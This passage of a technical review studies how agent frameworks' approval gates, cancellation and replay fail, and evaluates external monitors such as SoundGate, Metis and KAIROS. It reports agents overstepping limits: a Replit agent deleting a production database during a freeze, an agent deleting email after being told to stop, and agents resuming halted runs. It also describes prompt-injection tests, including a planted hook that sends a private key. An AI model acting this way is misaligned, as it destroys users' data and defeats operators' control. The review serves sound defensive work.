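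Khan describes the thirteen incidents as coming from "three independent trackers" (LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex), but the first two cover the same LangChain framework in two languages. The only LlamaIndex incident that Khan describes is one of the two about cancellation. The search also covered Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. It found no direct incidents in any of them, although Khan's probes found violations in all three.

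The six replay incidents raise a different doubt, because users may have reported intended behavior that surprised them. In one, a LangGraph.js user found that a resumed run started again from the beginning, and LangChain documents that a paused node restarts. Such reports still support Khan's claim about what operators expect, but they are weaker evidence of a defect.

### Three questions with one ID

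LangChain's release announcement, *LangGraph v0.4*, says a program can answer several interrupts at once by returning a list that matches each interrupt's ID to an answer. It calls the feature "perfect for parallel tool calls".

In *interrupt() calls in parallel tools generate identical IDs, making multi-interrupt resume impossible*, GitHub user AbhinaavRamesh describes a test of an agent with three drawing tools, each of which asks for approval before adding a shape to a canvas. A script stands in for the model and calls all three tools in one turn.

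1. All three tools reach their interrupts, and the run pauses.
2. The program collects three questions, one each for the circle, the square and the triangle. All three have the same ID.
3. The program builds its list of answers. Since a list of this kind holds one answer per ID, three answers collapse into one.
4. One tool can resume, and the other two are stuck. LangGraph raises no error.

AbhinaavRamesh traced the fault to how LangGraph computes an ID. LangGraph hashes a label for the running task, and tools called from the same node share that label. It also counts interrupts but leaves the count out of the hash, so AbhinaavRamesh proposed adding it.

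For the shop, this would mean a manager with three refunds to review could not approve the first and refuse the second. In the reported case, though, no shape appeared on the canvas without approval. The control failed to let actions through, which violates no clause of the barrier contract. This is still a serious fault in a control people are supposed to rely on, and a developer who cannot get approvals to work may be tempted to remove them.

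Other reports in the same area describe faults that could mislead the reviewer. jamesheavey filed a script to check whether LangGraph collects every interrupt when several tools run in parallel, after finding that some were missing. If an interrupt is missing, the reviewer never sees the request and can't refuse it. In an older report, *Resume value get reused when resuming parent graph which has subgraph*, chinazhangyujia (2024) described LangGraph reusing the answer to one interrupt for another. This fault is the most dangerous of the three, because a "yes" to a $40 refund could also release a $400 one. The report dates from December 2024, before the earliest of Khan's direct incidents.

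The record of fixes is mixed. AbhinaavRamesh's report was labeled as a bug awaiting a maintainer's confirmation. According to Khan, three bugs in the routing of parallel interrupts were closed together in January 2026, and the reports by AbhinaavRamesh and jamesheavey fit that description. LangGraph's maintainers have also merged a partial fix for nodes with a single interrupt. A more general issue filed by a maintainer was still open in July 2026. It concerns a node with two pending questions, which runs again after only one answer because LangGraph doesn't store each interrupt's identity.

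Khan cites this last issue as evidence that LangGraph's own developers expect a pause to act as a barrier. However, the preprint describes the issue in one place as tracking a defect and in another as open "as an enhancement". An enhancement request would be weaker evidence, because it can mean merely that a barrier would be useful, not that the framework fails to do what it should. In either case, the barrier in question would not hold back a refund on another branch.

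### The leak that nobody has reported

Khan acknowledges that none of the reports describes a sibling leak in which an effect landed while a person was deciding. Users have described resumed runs that started over and cancelled work that ran to the end, but the only reports related to sibling leaks, which Khan ranks as the most severe failure, are about misdirected questions and answers.

The preprint overstates how closely the reports on parallel interrupts match its sibling probes. Khan writes that the reports describe "exactly the shape" of those probes, but Khan defines the probes as having one approval gate beside an action that has no gate. In AbhinaavRamesh's example, all three parallel tools have a gate, so no ungated action could leak. Both cases involve parallel work and a pause, but a fix for one need not affect the other.

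Khan offers two reasons why a real leak might go unreported: the operator may never learn that the effect came before the rejection, or may blame the tool. A third is that reviewers probably approve most requests, and after an approval the early refund looks like a normal one. The leak may also be rare because few developers put an approval and the action it concerns on parallel branches. Finally, the search could have missed a complaint that used other words, such as "refund sent although I clicked no".

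### Users who could not cancel

The two cancellation incidents are closer to what Khan measured. In the first, a nested LangGraph graph kept running after it received Python's cancellation exception. In the second, a LlamaIndex workflow handler ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out.

Both reports suggest limits to the favorable results in Khan's tests. In his tests, an asynchronous LangGraph tool stopped cleanly, but no nested graph was involved. LlamaIndex produced no late effect after a timeout in his tests, but the user's handler kept running, perhaps because the user had a different release or a blocking function.

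Cancellation behavior can also change from one release to the next. A commit message shown on Coveralls, a test-coverage service, appears to come from LlamaIndex's workflow engine. According to the message, version 2.14.0 introduced a delay before the engine cancelled steps still running when another step ended the workflow. The fix cancels them immediately, as version 2.13.1 effectively did. After the minor upgrade, a refund step that the engine used to cancel in time could therefore have sent its request, even if the developer's own code had not changed.

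Much of the other material on cancellation is people asking how to do it. In *How to propagate cancellation across multi-level LangGraph agents*, a user describes a supervisor agent that calls a second agent, which calls a third. Each runs as a separate service and talks to the next over the network, partly through the A2A protocol. The user wants a click on "cancel" to stop the deepest agent that is still working and asks whether LangGraph supports this. The question shows that a team had deployed three layers of agents before it knew how to stop them, but the user does not report that anything ran after a cancellation, so it does not count as an incident.

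In another thread, *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, a respondent knew of no official way to stop a running graph at once and advised against cancelling it from outside. LangGraph saves its state only at the end of a superstep, so a node cancelled halfway has saved nothing, and LangGraph runs it again on resume. The respondent was concerned about lost work, such as half of a streamed answer, but the consequences would be worse with a refund. If the operator cancelled just after the node sent a refund request and later resumed the run, the node would send the request again. The customer would then have two refunds, even though cancellation and resumption had each behaved as the respondent describes. This failure is plausible, but Khan's probes do not measure it because they tested cancellation and replay separately.

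### A crash between two saves

Khan filed the report of the failure that has the most independent confirmation. A crash at a bad moment is enough to cause it, even with no approval gate or cancellation involved.

LangChain's *Durability* lists three modes a developer can choose from for saving a LangGraph run. In "sync" mode, LangGraph saves changes before the next step starts. LangChain's *durable execution*, in a copy from August 2025, says that this "ensures that every checkpoint is written before continuing execution", and mentions a small risk of losing a checkpoint in a crash only for "async" mode. A developer whose agent handles payments would naturally choose "sync".

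Khan's report concerns what happens inside that save. Suppose a node has just issued the lamp refund.

1. The node finishes. LangGraph now has two things to store: the node's result, and a checkpoint of the whole run that replaces the previous one.
2. It hands both to a shared pool of worker threads, and nothing forces the result to reach storage before the checkpoint.
3. The process crashes while LangGraph is saving the checkpoint.
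4. After the restart, LangGraph looks for the node's result. If the result was stored in time, LangGraph reuses it and the customer has one refund. Otherwise the node runs again and the customer has two.

After a crash injected at the same point, one machine repeated the node and another did not. A team could therefore test recovery on a laptop and see one refund, but have its production server issue two.

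Several other developers reproduced the duplicated effect on different operating systems and processors, including an Apple machine. Maintainers or other contributors opened three pull requests that propose making LangGraph store the result first. Khan's July 2026 preprint does not report that LangChain has merged any of them. Khan leaves the issue out of the thirteen because it is not a third party's report.

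LangChain's wording does not strictly exclude this failure, because it promises only that saving will finish before the next step starts, and the crash happens before then. The issue is still good evidence that a developer can choose the safest setting and get a duplicate. It is weaker evidence of harm, because Khan caused the crash deliberately and used only harmless local effects.

A related forum thread, *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*, reports that a storage component can pass all of LangGraph's conformance tests while accepting writes from two workers that both act as the owner of the same run. This could matter after a failed stop, if an operator starts a replacement for a worker that is still running. The thread's author tried having the component raise an error in such cases and tested 56 configurations. In 28 of them, the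 error was lost without a record because LangGraph drops it when another error is already in progress. The author proposes an additional test requiring any component described as enforcing ownership to visibly refuse writes from a replaced worker. Refusing those writes would protect the run's saved state, but it could not recall a refund that the old worker had already sent.

### Deployed agents that carried on

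Two episodes that drew more public attention than any issue-tracker report involve instructions more than stop controls. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software by chatting with a model, deleted a customer's production database during a declared freeze on changes. The freeze was an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had access to the production database, so the freeze held only as long as the model complied. There was no approval gate or cancellation control between the agent and the database that could have failed. Replit later decided to separate development databases from production ones, which addresses the actual weakness, the agent's access to production.

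In early 2026 an agent reportedly kept deleting a researcher's e-mail after she sent it a message telling it to stop. By her account, she had to go to the computer running the agent to end it. A typed message only adds to the model's input, so this too looks like a failed instruction, unless the messaging interface was supposed to treat "stop" as a command to end the run. Because deleting a mailbox takes many separate actions, even an imperfect cancellation could have saved the remaining messages. The researcher had no working control within reach, which is a different problem from a control that reports success while the work continues.

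Zhan and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They report that halting the runs did not end the activity, because agents that were started later resumed it.

### Why reports cannot give a rate

Thirteen incidents in about fourteen months don't show whether these failures are common or rare. A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of runs that paused for approval or that someone cancelled. No public source gives one, and Khan doesn't claim to have one. Six replay incidents would be alarming if developers had resumed a thousand paused runs in that time, but we could conclude very little from six in a hundred million, since most people who see a duplicate log line probably fix their code and never file a report.

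LangGraph has the largest public tracker of the six frameworks and the most widely used interrupt feature, so it would supply most of the reports even if all six failed equally often. Companies that pay for support may report problems privately. Several reports can also describe the same fault, as the three bugs that were closed together suggest, so a single bug that many people report looks like a common type of failure.

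The counts are also skewed because some failures are easier to notice than others. A node that runs twice leaves two lines in a log, and a customer who is charged twice complains. A refund that goes out seconds before the manager approves it gives no one a reason to complain. An effect that lands after a cancellation may be noticed only when someone compares the agent's log with the payment service's records, which people rarely do for a run they think is over. This difference alone could explain why there are six replay incidents and two cancellation incidents, so the ratio doesn't show which failure an operator should fix first.

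## Proofs and tests of an admission gate outside the framework

LangGraph's maintainers have merged a partial fix for interrupts, but their issue about a more general barrier was still open in July 2026. Khan argues that a complete fix can take only a few forms. He built one of them, SoundGate, which runs outside the agent framework and must release each effect before a tool performs it.

### Three outcomes for parallel branches

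The argument, which Khan calls a trichotomy, rests on two assumptions. Several branches of one step can run at the same time, and the effects on each branch commit independently. An approval gate pauses only its own branch, and nobody can answer it until the framework has returned control to the calling program. If a step contains both a gate and an effect on a parallel branch, at least one of the following must then be true:

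1. No effect on a parallel branch commits until every gate in the step has an answer, so branches with effects wait their turn (serialization).
2. Some effect commits during the pause (a leak).
3. Every effect waits for a verdict from a component that the step's own schedule doesn't control (mediated admission).

To prove this, suppose the refund for the broken lamp is on the parallel branch. The branches are independent, so the refund can reach its commit point while the decision is still pending. If nothing makes it wait, it commits before the decision, which is a leak. If the step's own schedule makes it wait, the schedule delays every branch that has an effect, which is serialization. If anything else makes it wait, that component has to hold the refund until someone decides, which is mediated admission.

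The proof is weakest in the part about the schedule. A scheduler could delay the refund and let a harmless shipping notice go out. The proof works only if that notice counts as a leak, which requires the broad reading of the barrier contract, where a pause covers the whole run. On the narrow reading, delaying only the branches that need approval is a legitimate fourth option. The OpenAI SDK already does something similar by holding the tool calls that a developer has marked and running the others.

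The proof requires the admission component to be outside the step's schedule, but not outside the framework. A framework could meet that condition by keeping its own record of decisions and consulting it before any tool acts. Khan says this explicitly and gives practical reasons for an external gate. One gate can serve several frameworks and versions, and an operator can install it without waiting for each vendor to fix its scheduler. A gate inside the framework would have advantages too, because the framework already dispatches the tools and records which runs are paused.

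### What a monitor can enforce

How much any such gate can guarantee is an older question. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program just before it breaks a rule. A monitor of this kind has no information about the future, so it can enforce a rule only if every violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can repair it. Write P(σ) for "the execution σ obeys the rule" and σ[..i] for the first i steps of σ. The two conditions are then:

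- ¬P(σ) ⇒ ¬P(σ[..i]) for some i
- ¬P(τ) ⇒ ¬P(τσ) for every finite execution τ and every continuation σ

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. The clauses of the barrier contract are safety properties because once a log shows a rejection followed by the refund, no later entry can undo the violation. "Every approved refund is eventually paid" is not one, since the payment could still come later. In a similar example from Schneider, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the provider from doing anything else instead, but it can't make the provider deliver.

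Monitors can't even enforce all safety properties. A monitor can't ensure that nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, because it can't stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) generalizes this by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. In the paper's example, a monitor that controls logins can block them for three units of time after a failure, but it can't guarantee that a delivery follows a request within three units. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) extends the distinction to graded levels of control. In the shop, a gate can therefore refuse every refund after a deadline, but it can't ensure that an approved refund is paid before a deadline.

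Halting a whole agent over one refund would also stop its harmless work. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can instead suppress a single action, insert actions of their own, or do both. The paper proves that these powers don't always make more rules enforceable. If a program may attempt any sequence of actions, and the monitor must pass on each permitted action before it considers the next, all of these monitors enforce exactly the safety properties. They can enforce more if some changes to the sequence don't affect the result. For instance, a monitor can drop an unauthenticated login because a later authenticated login has the same result either way.

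Khan classifies SoundGate as a suppressing monitor because it blocks one effect and lets the agent continue. But a hold is also a delay, and Ligatti and colleagues point out that delay can change the behavior of a program that needs a result before it continues. For example, an agent that receives "held" instead of a payment reference might tell the customer that the money is on its way.

Ligatti and colleagues also set two requirements for a monitor. Soundness means that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparency means that it leaves the meaning of permitted behavior unchanged. A gate that refuses every refund is sound, so a useful test must also check that legitimate refunds get through.

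### SoundGate's admission rule

SoundGate is a small program written in Rust. A wrapper around each tool sends it a submission, and the tool performs the effect only if SoundGate returns a release. The submission names the run, gives a key for the effect and states whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate then applies these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
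3. If someone has rejected this effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, record the effect as released and return a release.

The lamp's refund could meet each of these checks. The table follows it through three separate runs.

| Run | Event | Gate's reply | Refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The tool submits the refund while an approval question is open | Held | 0 |
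| A | The manager rejects the refund | Refused | 0 |
| A | A retry submits it again | Refused, rejected earlier | 0 |
| B | The tool submits the refund, and the manager approves it | Held, then released | 1 |
| B | The framework reruns the step, which submits the refund again | Refused, duplicate | 1 |
| C | The operator cancels while a worker thread is checking for fraud | Run marked as cancelled | 0 |
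| C | The thread finishes its check and submits the refund | Refused, run cancelled | 0 |

The order of the checks matters in run B. If SoundGate checked whether a refund needed approval before it checked for duplicates, it would hold the repeated refund as a new request. A manager who approved it would pay the customer twice.

SoundGate does not record whether a run is paused. It holds the refund only because the submission is flagged as needing approval. If the wrapper submits the e-mail announcing the refund without that flag, SoundGate releases the e-mail while the manager is still deciding. SoundGate therefore implements the narrow reading of the contract, although Khan measured the leaks under the broad one. A developer who forgets to mark the e-mail tool in the OpenAI SDK could just as easily forget the flag in SoundGate. SoundGate adds more in LangGraph, where an effect in a node's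 code has no approval setting of its own.

LangGraph returns a "no" to the node that raised the interrupt, so the developer must also send the rejection to SoundGate under the refund's run and key. SoundGate checks each decision against a code computed from a shared secret, which prevents another program on the network from forging an approval.

A hold can last forever, so an operator who wants a limit can add a watchdog, a separate program that rejects any effect still waiting after a set time. Khan tested one with a half-second limit, and the held effect never happened, even when a valid approval arrived later.

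### Who names the effect

SoundGate identifies an effect by its run and key together. If it used the key alone and two customers' runs both called their effect "charge_card", a rejection in one run would block the charge in the other, and a charge waiting for approval in one could silently replace the charge waiting in the other. Payment services commonly avoid such collisions by requiring keys that are unique everywhere, so every program that creates a key has to make sure it is unique.

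Using the pair has a drawback that Khan doesn't discuss. If the customer complains twice and each message starts its own run, SoundGate treats the refunds as two different effects and can release both, even if both keys contain the same order number. The payment service could catch the repeat if the tools also sent it that key. A paused run must also keep the same name when it resumes, or SoundGate will treat a replay as new.

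Khan describes three ways to create the key:

- The developer names the effect in the wrapper, for example "refund:" followed by the order number. All of the tests inside frameworks used names chosen this way.
- The wrapper computes the key from the tool's arguments. This works if a replay repeats the arguments exactly. But if the replay also calls the model again, the model may word an e-mail slightly differently, and the new text would produce a new key.
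- The wrapper reuses the framework's identifier for the tool call. If the framework creates a new identifier on each attempt, SoundGate can't recognize a repeat.

A wrapper that creates a fresh key for every attempt gives the same refund two identities, so in LangGraph the customer could be paid twice, as without the gate. Khan says mistakes with keys fail safely because no single identity can be released twice, but that guarantee doesn't stop the same refund from being released under two identities. Giving two genuine refunds the same key is a safer mistake, because SoundGate refuses the second one and the refusal is visible.

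### Verification of the core

Khan checked the admission rule with several formal tools. TLA+ is a language for describing how a system moves between states. TLC explores the states of such a description, and TLAPS checks proofs about it. Verus is a proof tool for Rust, and Loom runs concurrent Rust code through its possible thread orderings.

| Method | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verus | A model of the rule, one operation at a time | 11 items verified |
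| TLA+ with TLC | A model with up to four runs and three keys, in every order of operations | 74,805,201 states, no violation |
| TLA+ with TLAPS | The same model with any number of runs and keys | All 68 proof obligations met |
| Loom | The Rust code with two competing threads | 3 test programs, no failure |
| Comparison testing | The Rust code and an executable model, given the same random operations | 12 million operations, no difference |

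The 74.8 million states come from combining 93 possible states for each of four runs. While a run is open, each effect is new, held, released or rejected, which gives 4³ = 64 combinations for three keys. Cancelling the run drops the holds and leaves 3³ = 27. A closed run keeps no details about its effects, so it adds only two states, depending on whether someone cancelled it before it closed. The total is 93 states per run, and 93⁴ is 74,805,201. Khan's smaller search with three runs found 804,357 states, which is 93³, so the runs behave as independent copies, as the design intends. The large total is therefore less impressive than it seems, because a fourth run adds many combinations but little new behavior. The TLAPS proof is the stronger result because it has no limit on the number of runs.

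Verus, TLC and TLAPS check models that Khan wrote to match the Rust code. If he had made a mistake in the translation, the proofs would still be valid but would describe a different program. The models also leave out Rust's standard library, the network connection and the disk.

Comparison testing is the main link between the model and the code, and Khan accurately calls this link evidence rather than proof. The tests found no difference in 12 million random operations. They would very probably have found one if the chance of a difference were above about 1 in 4 million per operation, though this estimate applies only to operations drawn in the same way. For two runs with two keys, Khan also compared the model and the code on every possible operation from every state, 14,580 cases in all. To check that his tests could detect faults, he deliberately put five into the code. The exhaustive comparison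 caught four, and Loom caught the fifth, which appears only when a decision and a cancellation arrive at almost the same time.

Randomized testing also showed that resubmitting a held effect with approval switched off released it and left the old hold in place, so a later approval could release it again. Model checking then found that a late rejection could mark an already released effect as rejected. Khan fixed both defects. His preprint names a different pair in another passage, one involving keys reused across runs and one in clearing the records of closed runs, so the total number is unclear. The preprint's pseudocode also lacks part of the first fix, so a gate copied literally from it would release a held refund without a decision if the refund were resubmitted with approval switched off.

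### Repair tests on frameworks and live models

Khan then connected SoundGate to all six frameworks and repeated the scenarios that had failed. SoundGate held effects on parallel branches, and a rejection prevented them. It refused repeated effects in both versions of LangGraph, and it refused the late effects of cancelled runs. Each test gave the same verdict in five repetitions. CrewAI has no approval gate to repair, so its tests covered only cancellation and timeout. On Temporal, the durable-execution engine, SoundGate also held a parallel effect while the workflow waited for a decision.

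SoundGate has no timeout rule of its own. In the CrewAI timeout test, it refused late submissions as coming from a cancelled run, so the test program must have cancelled the run at the gate when the deadline passed. An operator would have to arrange this cancellation too. CrewAI still kept its caller waiting past the deadline, because SoundGate can block a tool's effect but can't stop the tool from running. For the two versions of LangGraph, Khan describes tests of the leak, replay and cancellation inside the framework but no separate timeout test, although the same refusal should apply.

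In experiments with live models on LangGraph, SoundGate reduced the leaks from 215 in 1,200 runs to none. Only those 215 runs tested the gate, because in the other 985 the model never proposed the plan that causes a leak. SoundGate also held every effect that had leaked in the live runs on LlamaIndex and LangGraph.js, and in the runs where a support ticket contained a malicious instruction. In the main experiment, however, the operator always answered with a rejection, so a gate that refused everything would have scored just as well.

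A smaller experiment tested whether legitimate effects get through. Khan ran GPT-4o on twenty retail episodes of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, once with SoundGate and once without. The test approved every database change immediately. SoundGate released all twenty changes, taking a median of 1.1 milliseconds each, in episodes that lasted about 37 seconds. The agent did worse with the gate in five episodes and better in three, which Khan attributes to random variation because SoundGate refused nothing. That seems right, but twenty releases without a refusal are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 14%. Episodes also averaged only about one change each, so keys had little opportunity to collide.

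All of this evidence comes from Khan, who built the gate. He also defined the violations and gave SoundGate one property for each kind, so a clean result on his own scenarios would be expected. Nobody is known to have repeated the tests. An independent trial would take little effort, because SoundGate is available as a Python package and the wrapper takes 22 lines. In a real agent, most of the work would be finding every tool that needs the wrapper. Any tool the developer misses bypasses the gate unless the operating system blocks it.

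### The cost of a durable record

SoundGate normally keeps its records in memory. If it crashes, it loses its record of released refunds and cancelled runs, so a replay after the restart could pay a customer twice. In durable mode, it writes each change to a log and waits for the disk to confirm before it replies. When Khan killed the durable version in the middle of a run and restarted it, it still rejected duplicates of earlier effects and any effects from cancelled runs. Durable mode doesn't save holds, so after a restart a tool has to resubmit any refund that was waiting.

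| Mode, on Khan's workstation | Clients at once | Median time per release | Releases per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| In memory | 1 | 0.05 ms | 16,889 |
| In memory | 128 | 0.33 ms | 325,548 |
| Durable, with shared disk writes | 1 | 9.7 ms | 124 |
| Durable, with shared disk writes | 128 | 6.9 ms | 11,984 |

Durable mode can handle many clients because one disk write can cover many releases. The 1.1 milliseconds in the benchmark test is well below the durable figures, so it probably comes from the non-durable mode. A ten-millisecond delay would hardly matter for a refund that waits minutes for a manager's approval, but it could for a tool that makes hundreds of small changes in sequence.

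Availability is a larger concern. If a wrapper can't reach SoundGate, it refuses the effect, so an outage at the gate stops every refund. Khan also built a version with three copies of the gate. After he killed the leading copy, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still recognized an effect that the killed copy had released. With an added network delay of 10 milliseconds per round trip, each release took about 21 milliseconds. The proofs don't cover the software that keeps the copies consistent.

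### A cancellation that arrives after the release

A release is permission to act, and some time passes before the tool uses it. Suppose the operator cancels in that interval:

1. SoundGate releases the refund.
2. The operator cancels the run. SoundGate marks the run as cancelled and confirms.
3. The tool, which already has its release, sends the request to the payment service.

The refund takes effect after the operator has observed the stop, which violates the barrier contract's cancellation clause. It doesn't violate SoundGate's property, which covers only submissions that arrive after the cancellation. Khan acknowledges that no gate can recall a payment already in progress at an outside service. But in his example the tool has already sent the request, whereas this refund could still have been stopped when the operator clicked.

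How long the interval lasts depends on where the developer puts the wrapper. If the wrapper surrounds only the line that sends the request, the interval may last less than a millisecond. If it surrounds the whole refund tool, including a five-second fraud check, a cancellation can come almost five seconds before the request and still fail to stop it.

In Basin and colleagues' terms, the refund stops being controllable when SoundGate releases it. SoundGate can't observe what follows either, because its protocol has no message for a tool to report that it has finished. Adding one would let SoundGate delay its confirmation until every released effect had either happened or failed. The operator would wait longer for the confirmation but could trust it. Alternatively, the payment service could itself refuse requests from cancelled runs, as the receiving end did in the study of authorization revocation.

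### A release that never produces an effect

A crash in the same interval causes the opposite problem. SoundGate records the refund as released, but the tool's process crashes before sending the request. When the framework restarts the step, the wrapper submits the refund again under the same run and key. SoundGate finds the earlier release and rejects the new submission as a duplicate, so the customer doesn't receive the refund.

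The same thing can happen if SoundGate itself crashes. In durable mode it writes the release to disk before it replies, so a crash between the two steps leaves a recorded release that the tool never received. Khan's proof sketch for this mode covers the case and concludes that the retry can never produce a second release. He treats this outcome as safe, and it does prevent duplicates. This guarantee, which engineers call "at most once", satisfies the contract because the contract forbids duplicate refunds but doesn't require that a refund be issued at all.

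The agent may not notice the loss. Khan's wrapper returns a refusal as an ordinary result, meaning that the tool did not perform the effect, and the run continues. The refusal is the same whether the first attempt paid the customer or crashed before paying, so a model that receives "duplicate" could reasonably tell the customer that the refund has already gone out.

To resolve this, the developer has to query the payment service. If the service can look up a refund by its key, the wrapper can check after a duplicate refusal and arrange a new release if no refund exists. If the service also honors idempotency keys, repeating the request is safe even when the first is still on its way. Without either feature, the outcome stays unknown, as Trofimov and Novikov found for timeouts, and the operator has to choose which error to risk. For the lamp, a missing refund is probably the better risk, because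 the customer will complain and the shop can pay by hand. For a warning about a dangerous product, sending the message twice would be better than not sending it.

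## Trials of other enforcement points: runtime, operating system and multi-agent controller

SoundGate depends on developers to wrap every tool. Other researchers put the check where an agent's actions already have to pass, such as the runtime that starts the tools, the edge of a virtual machine, the operating system's kernel, or a program on each host that holds the credentials. Most of them aimed to contain agents that follow malicious instructions or act on corrupted data, not to repair approval gates, and designed their tests accordingly. But all these systems must hold back an effect before it commits, and the location of the check determines which effects they can hold back.

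### One gate inside the runtime

The runtime is the obvious place to repair the sibling leak, because it receives all the tool calls that a model requests in one turn. Yu (2026) describes *Metis*, a runtime that takes advantage of this. Permission can come from a person at the screen, another program through a protocol, or a preset policy when nobody is present (a "headless" run). In Metis, all three lead to the same gate, and built-in tools, plug-ins and MCP tools go through the same registry before they run.

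When a turn contains several calls, Metis starts none of the permitted ones until it has an answer to every pending question. An unmarked e-mail in the same turn as the lamp's refund would therefore wait for the manager's answer. The OpenAI SDK that Khan tested, by contrast, ran such calls during the pause. Metis in effect applies Khan's serialization within a single turn, which also delays harmless lookups.

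If the manager refuses, Metis returns an error for the refund. The e-mail has its own permission, so under the rules Yu describes it would still go out, but later. The delay gives the manager time to cancel the run, but the manager has to know that the e-mail is waiting.

Metis treats cancellation mainly as a record-keeping problem. Model providers may reject a conversation in which a tool call has no result, so Metis pairs every call with one, whether the call succeeded, failed or never started. If a cancellation arrives after Metis has saved the model's request but before it has saved the results, Metis adds a placeholder that marks the call as interrupted. This makes the conversation valid again but doesn't undo a refund or establish whether one went out, so a model that interprets "interrupted" as "not done" might request the refund again. Background calls add to the uncertainty because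 they return a handshake before their effect happens, so the record of a run can be complete while an e-mail is still being sent.

The evaluation is narrow, as Yu, an independent researcher, acknowledges. Ten injected-fault cases covered errors, timeouts, cancellation and restarts. In one, a tool wrote a file and then failed, and the change stayed in place. Two others showed that Metis can't always match results to calls when two calls share an identifier. To test permissions, Yu submitted one permitted and one forbidden action through each of five routes, including the shell and MCP. The gate returned the correct decision for all ten, but the test never executed the actions. It therefore shows that the same rules apply to all five routes, but doesn't show that every effect waits for a decision. A test like Khan's, which places a logged effect beside a call that awaits approval, would be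 a better test of the rule for batches.

Once it has the answers, Metis runs calls in parallel unless they could interfere with one another. In 30 paired runs of five small local operations, this took a median of 14 milliseconds, compared with 26 when Metis ran them in sequence. The scheduler relies on each tool's behavior being declared correctly, so a tool that writes data but is declared harmless can run at the wrong time. Metis also has a mode that lets users bypass most approvals. In this mode, some fixed checks still run, followed by a classifier, but if the classifier fails, the call goes ahead.

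### Holding effects at the edge of a virtual machine

A permitted call can start a script, and a gate that checks the call's name and arguments can't detect what the script does. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running the whole agent in a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent needs no changes and can be closed-source. A monitor on the host controls the channels through which the agent's working files and network traffic leave the microVM, and a write by a script looks the same there as a write by a tool.

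The monitor uses a policy file that lists the sources the operator trusts and the destinations that may receive sensitive data. It releases an effect if the values that determine what the effect does, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source and the data may go to that destination. It refuses any effect that an explicit rule forbids. It defers all other decisions to what Hempel and colleagues call an oracle, which can be a person or a second language model.

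Deferring helps because a harmful action often looks ordinary at first. In an example from the paper, an agent follows a setup guide and installs a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent commits code. Many projects use such hooks, so the monitor holds the new file and lets the agent continue with a private copy. The next commit runs the hook, which tries to send the user's private key to an attacker. The policy blocks that request, and the attempt gives the oracle good reason to discard the hook as well.

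How long the monitor can wait depends on what the agent needs back:

| Kind of effect | Example in the shop | What the agent gets meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Stageable | Changing a file of refund records | A private copy that includes the change |
| Stallable | Asking the payment service for a refund | A stand-in reply |
| Blocking | Fetching an order from an outside service | Nothing until the decision |

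The prototype treats network requests that change something as stallable and those that fetch something as blocking. This rule is rough, because a payment service usually returns a reference number for the agent to use. Before the agent sends out text based on a stand-in reply, Kairos gets a decision on the held request. The prototype does the same before any further request that changes something, so an e-mail sent through a web service couldn't go out before a decision on the refund it announces.

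After a refusal, Kairos discards the held request and any staged files, but it can't restore the agent's memory to its earlier state. It sends the agent a notice that the effect never happened, and the agent has to take that into account.

A shop could use Kairos for approvals by making the manager the oracle, but the policy checks where values come from, not how much an action matters. A refund whose amount and recipient come from a trusted order system would go through without the manager's approval. To review every refund, the shop would have to leave the payment service off the policy's list, because Kairos defers any request whose destination isn't on it.

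Hempel and colleagues tested the defense on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 cases in which the agent reads a malicious instruction while it works. Both the agent and the oracle were GPT-4.1. For comparison, Progent checks tool calls against a policy that a model derives from the task, and CaMeL runs a program fixed before the task begins.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
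|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, refusing all it would defer | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |

The researchers ran each configuration once, so the 2.4-point gain over the undefended agent, about two tasks, may be chance. The loss under strict refusal is far too large to be chance, and it shows how much legitimate work a monitor blocks if it must refuse every effect it can't approve under its policy. The experiment can't separate the contribution of waiting from that of the oracle, because the strict version removed both. An oracle that decides every doubtful effect immediately might recover much of the same work, but the experiment didn't test this.

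Long holds reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the agent completed 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without a defense. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, and tasks that continued past two or more kept 62%.

None of these runs used the microVM. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers replaced the part that executes tools with an adapter that passed each call to the monitor. The runs therefore test only the monitor's decisions. Hempel and colleagues separately measured the speed of the microVM boundary, at about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.15 per network request. The guarantee that no effect leaves before release holds even for a hostile agent, if the agent has no other way out, the host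 and monitor work correctly, and the company that serves the model doesn't help the attacker. The judgment about trusted values also depends on the agent not disguising where a value came from.

### Holding system calls in the kernel

To open a file, start another program or connect to a network, a program must send the operating system's kernel a request, known as a system call. In *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026), the kernel suspends each relevant system call from a tool until a separate program allows or denies it. Little of an encrypted connection is readable at this level, so all outside traffic also passes through a proxy that decrypts it and checks each request's address and content.

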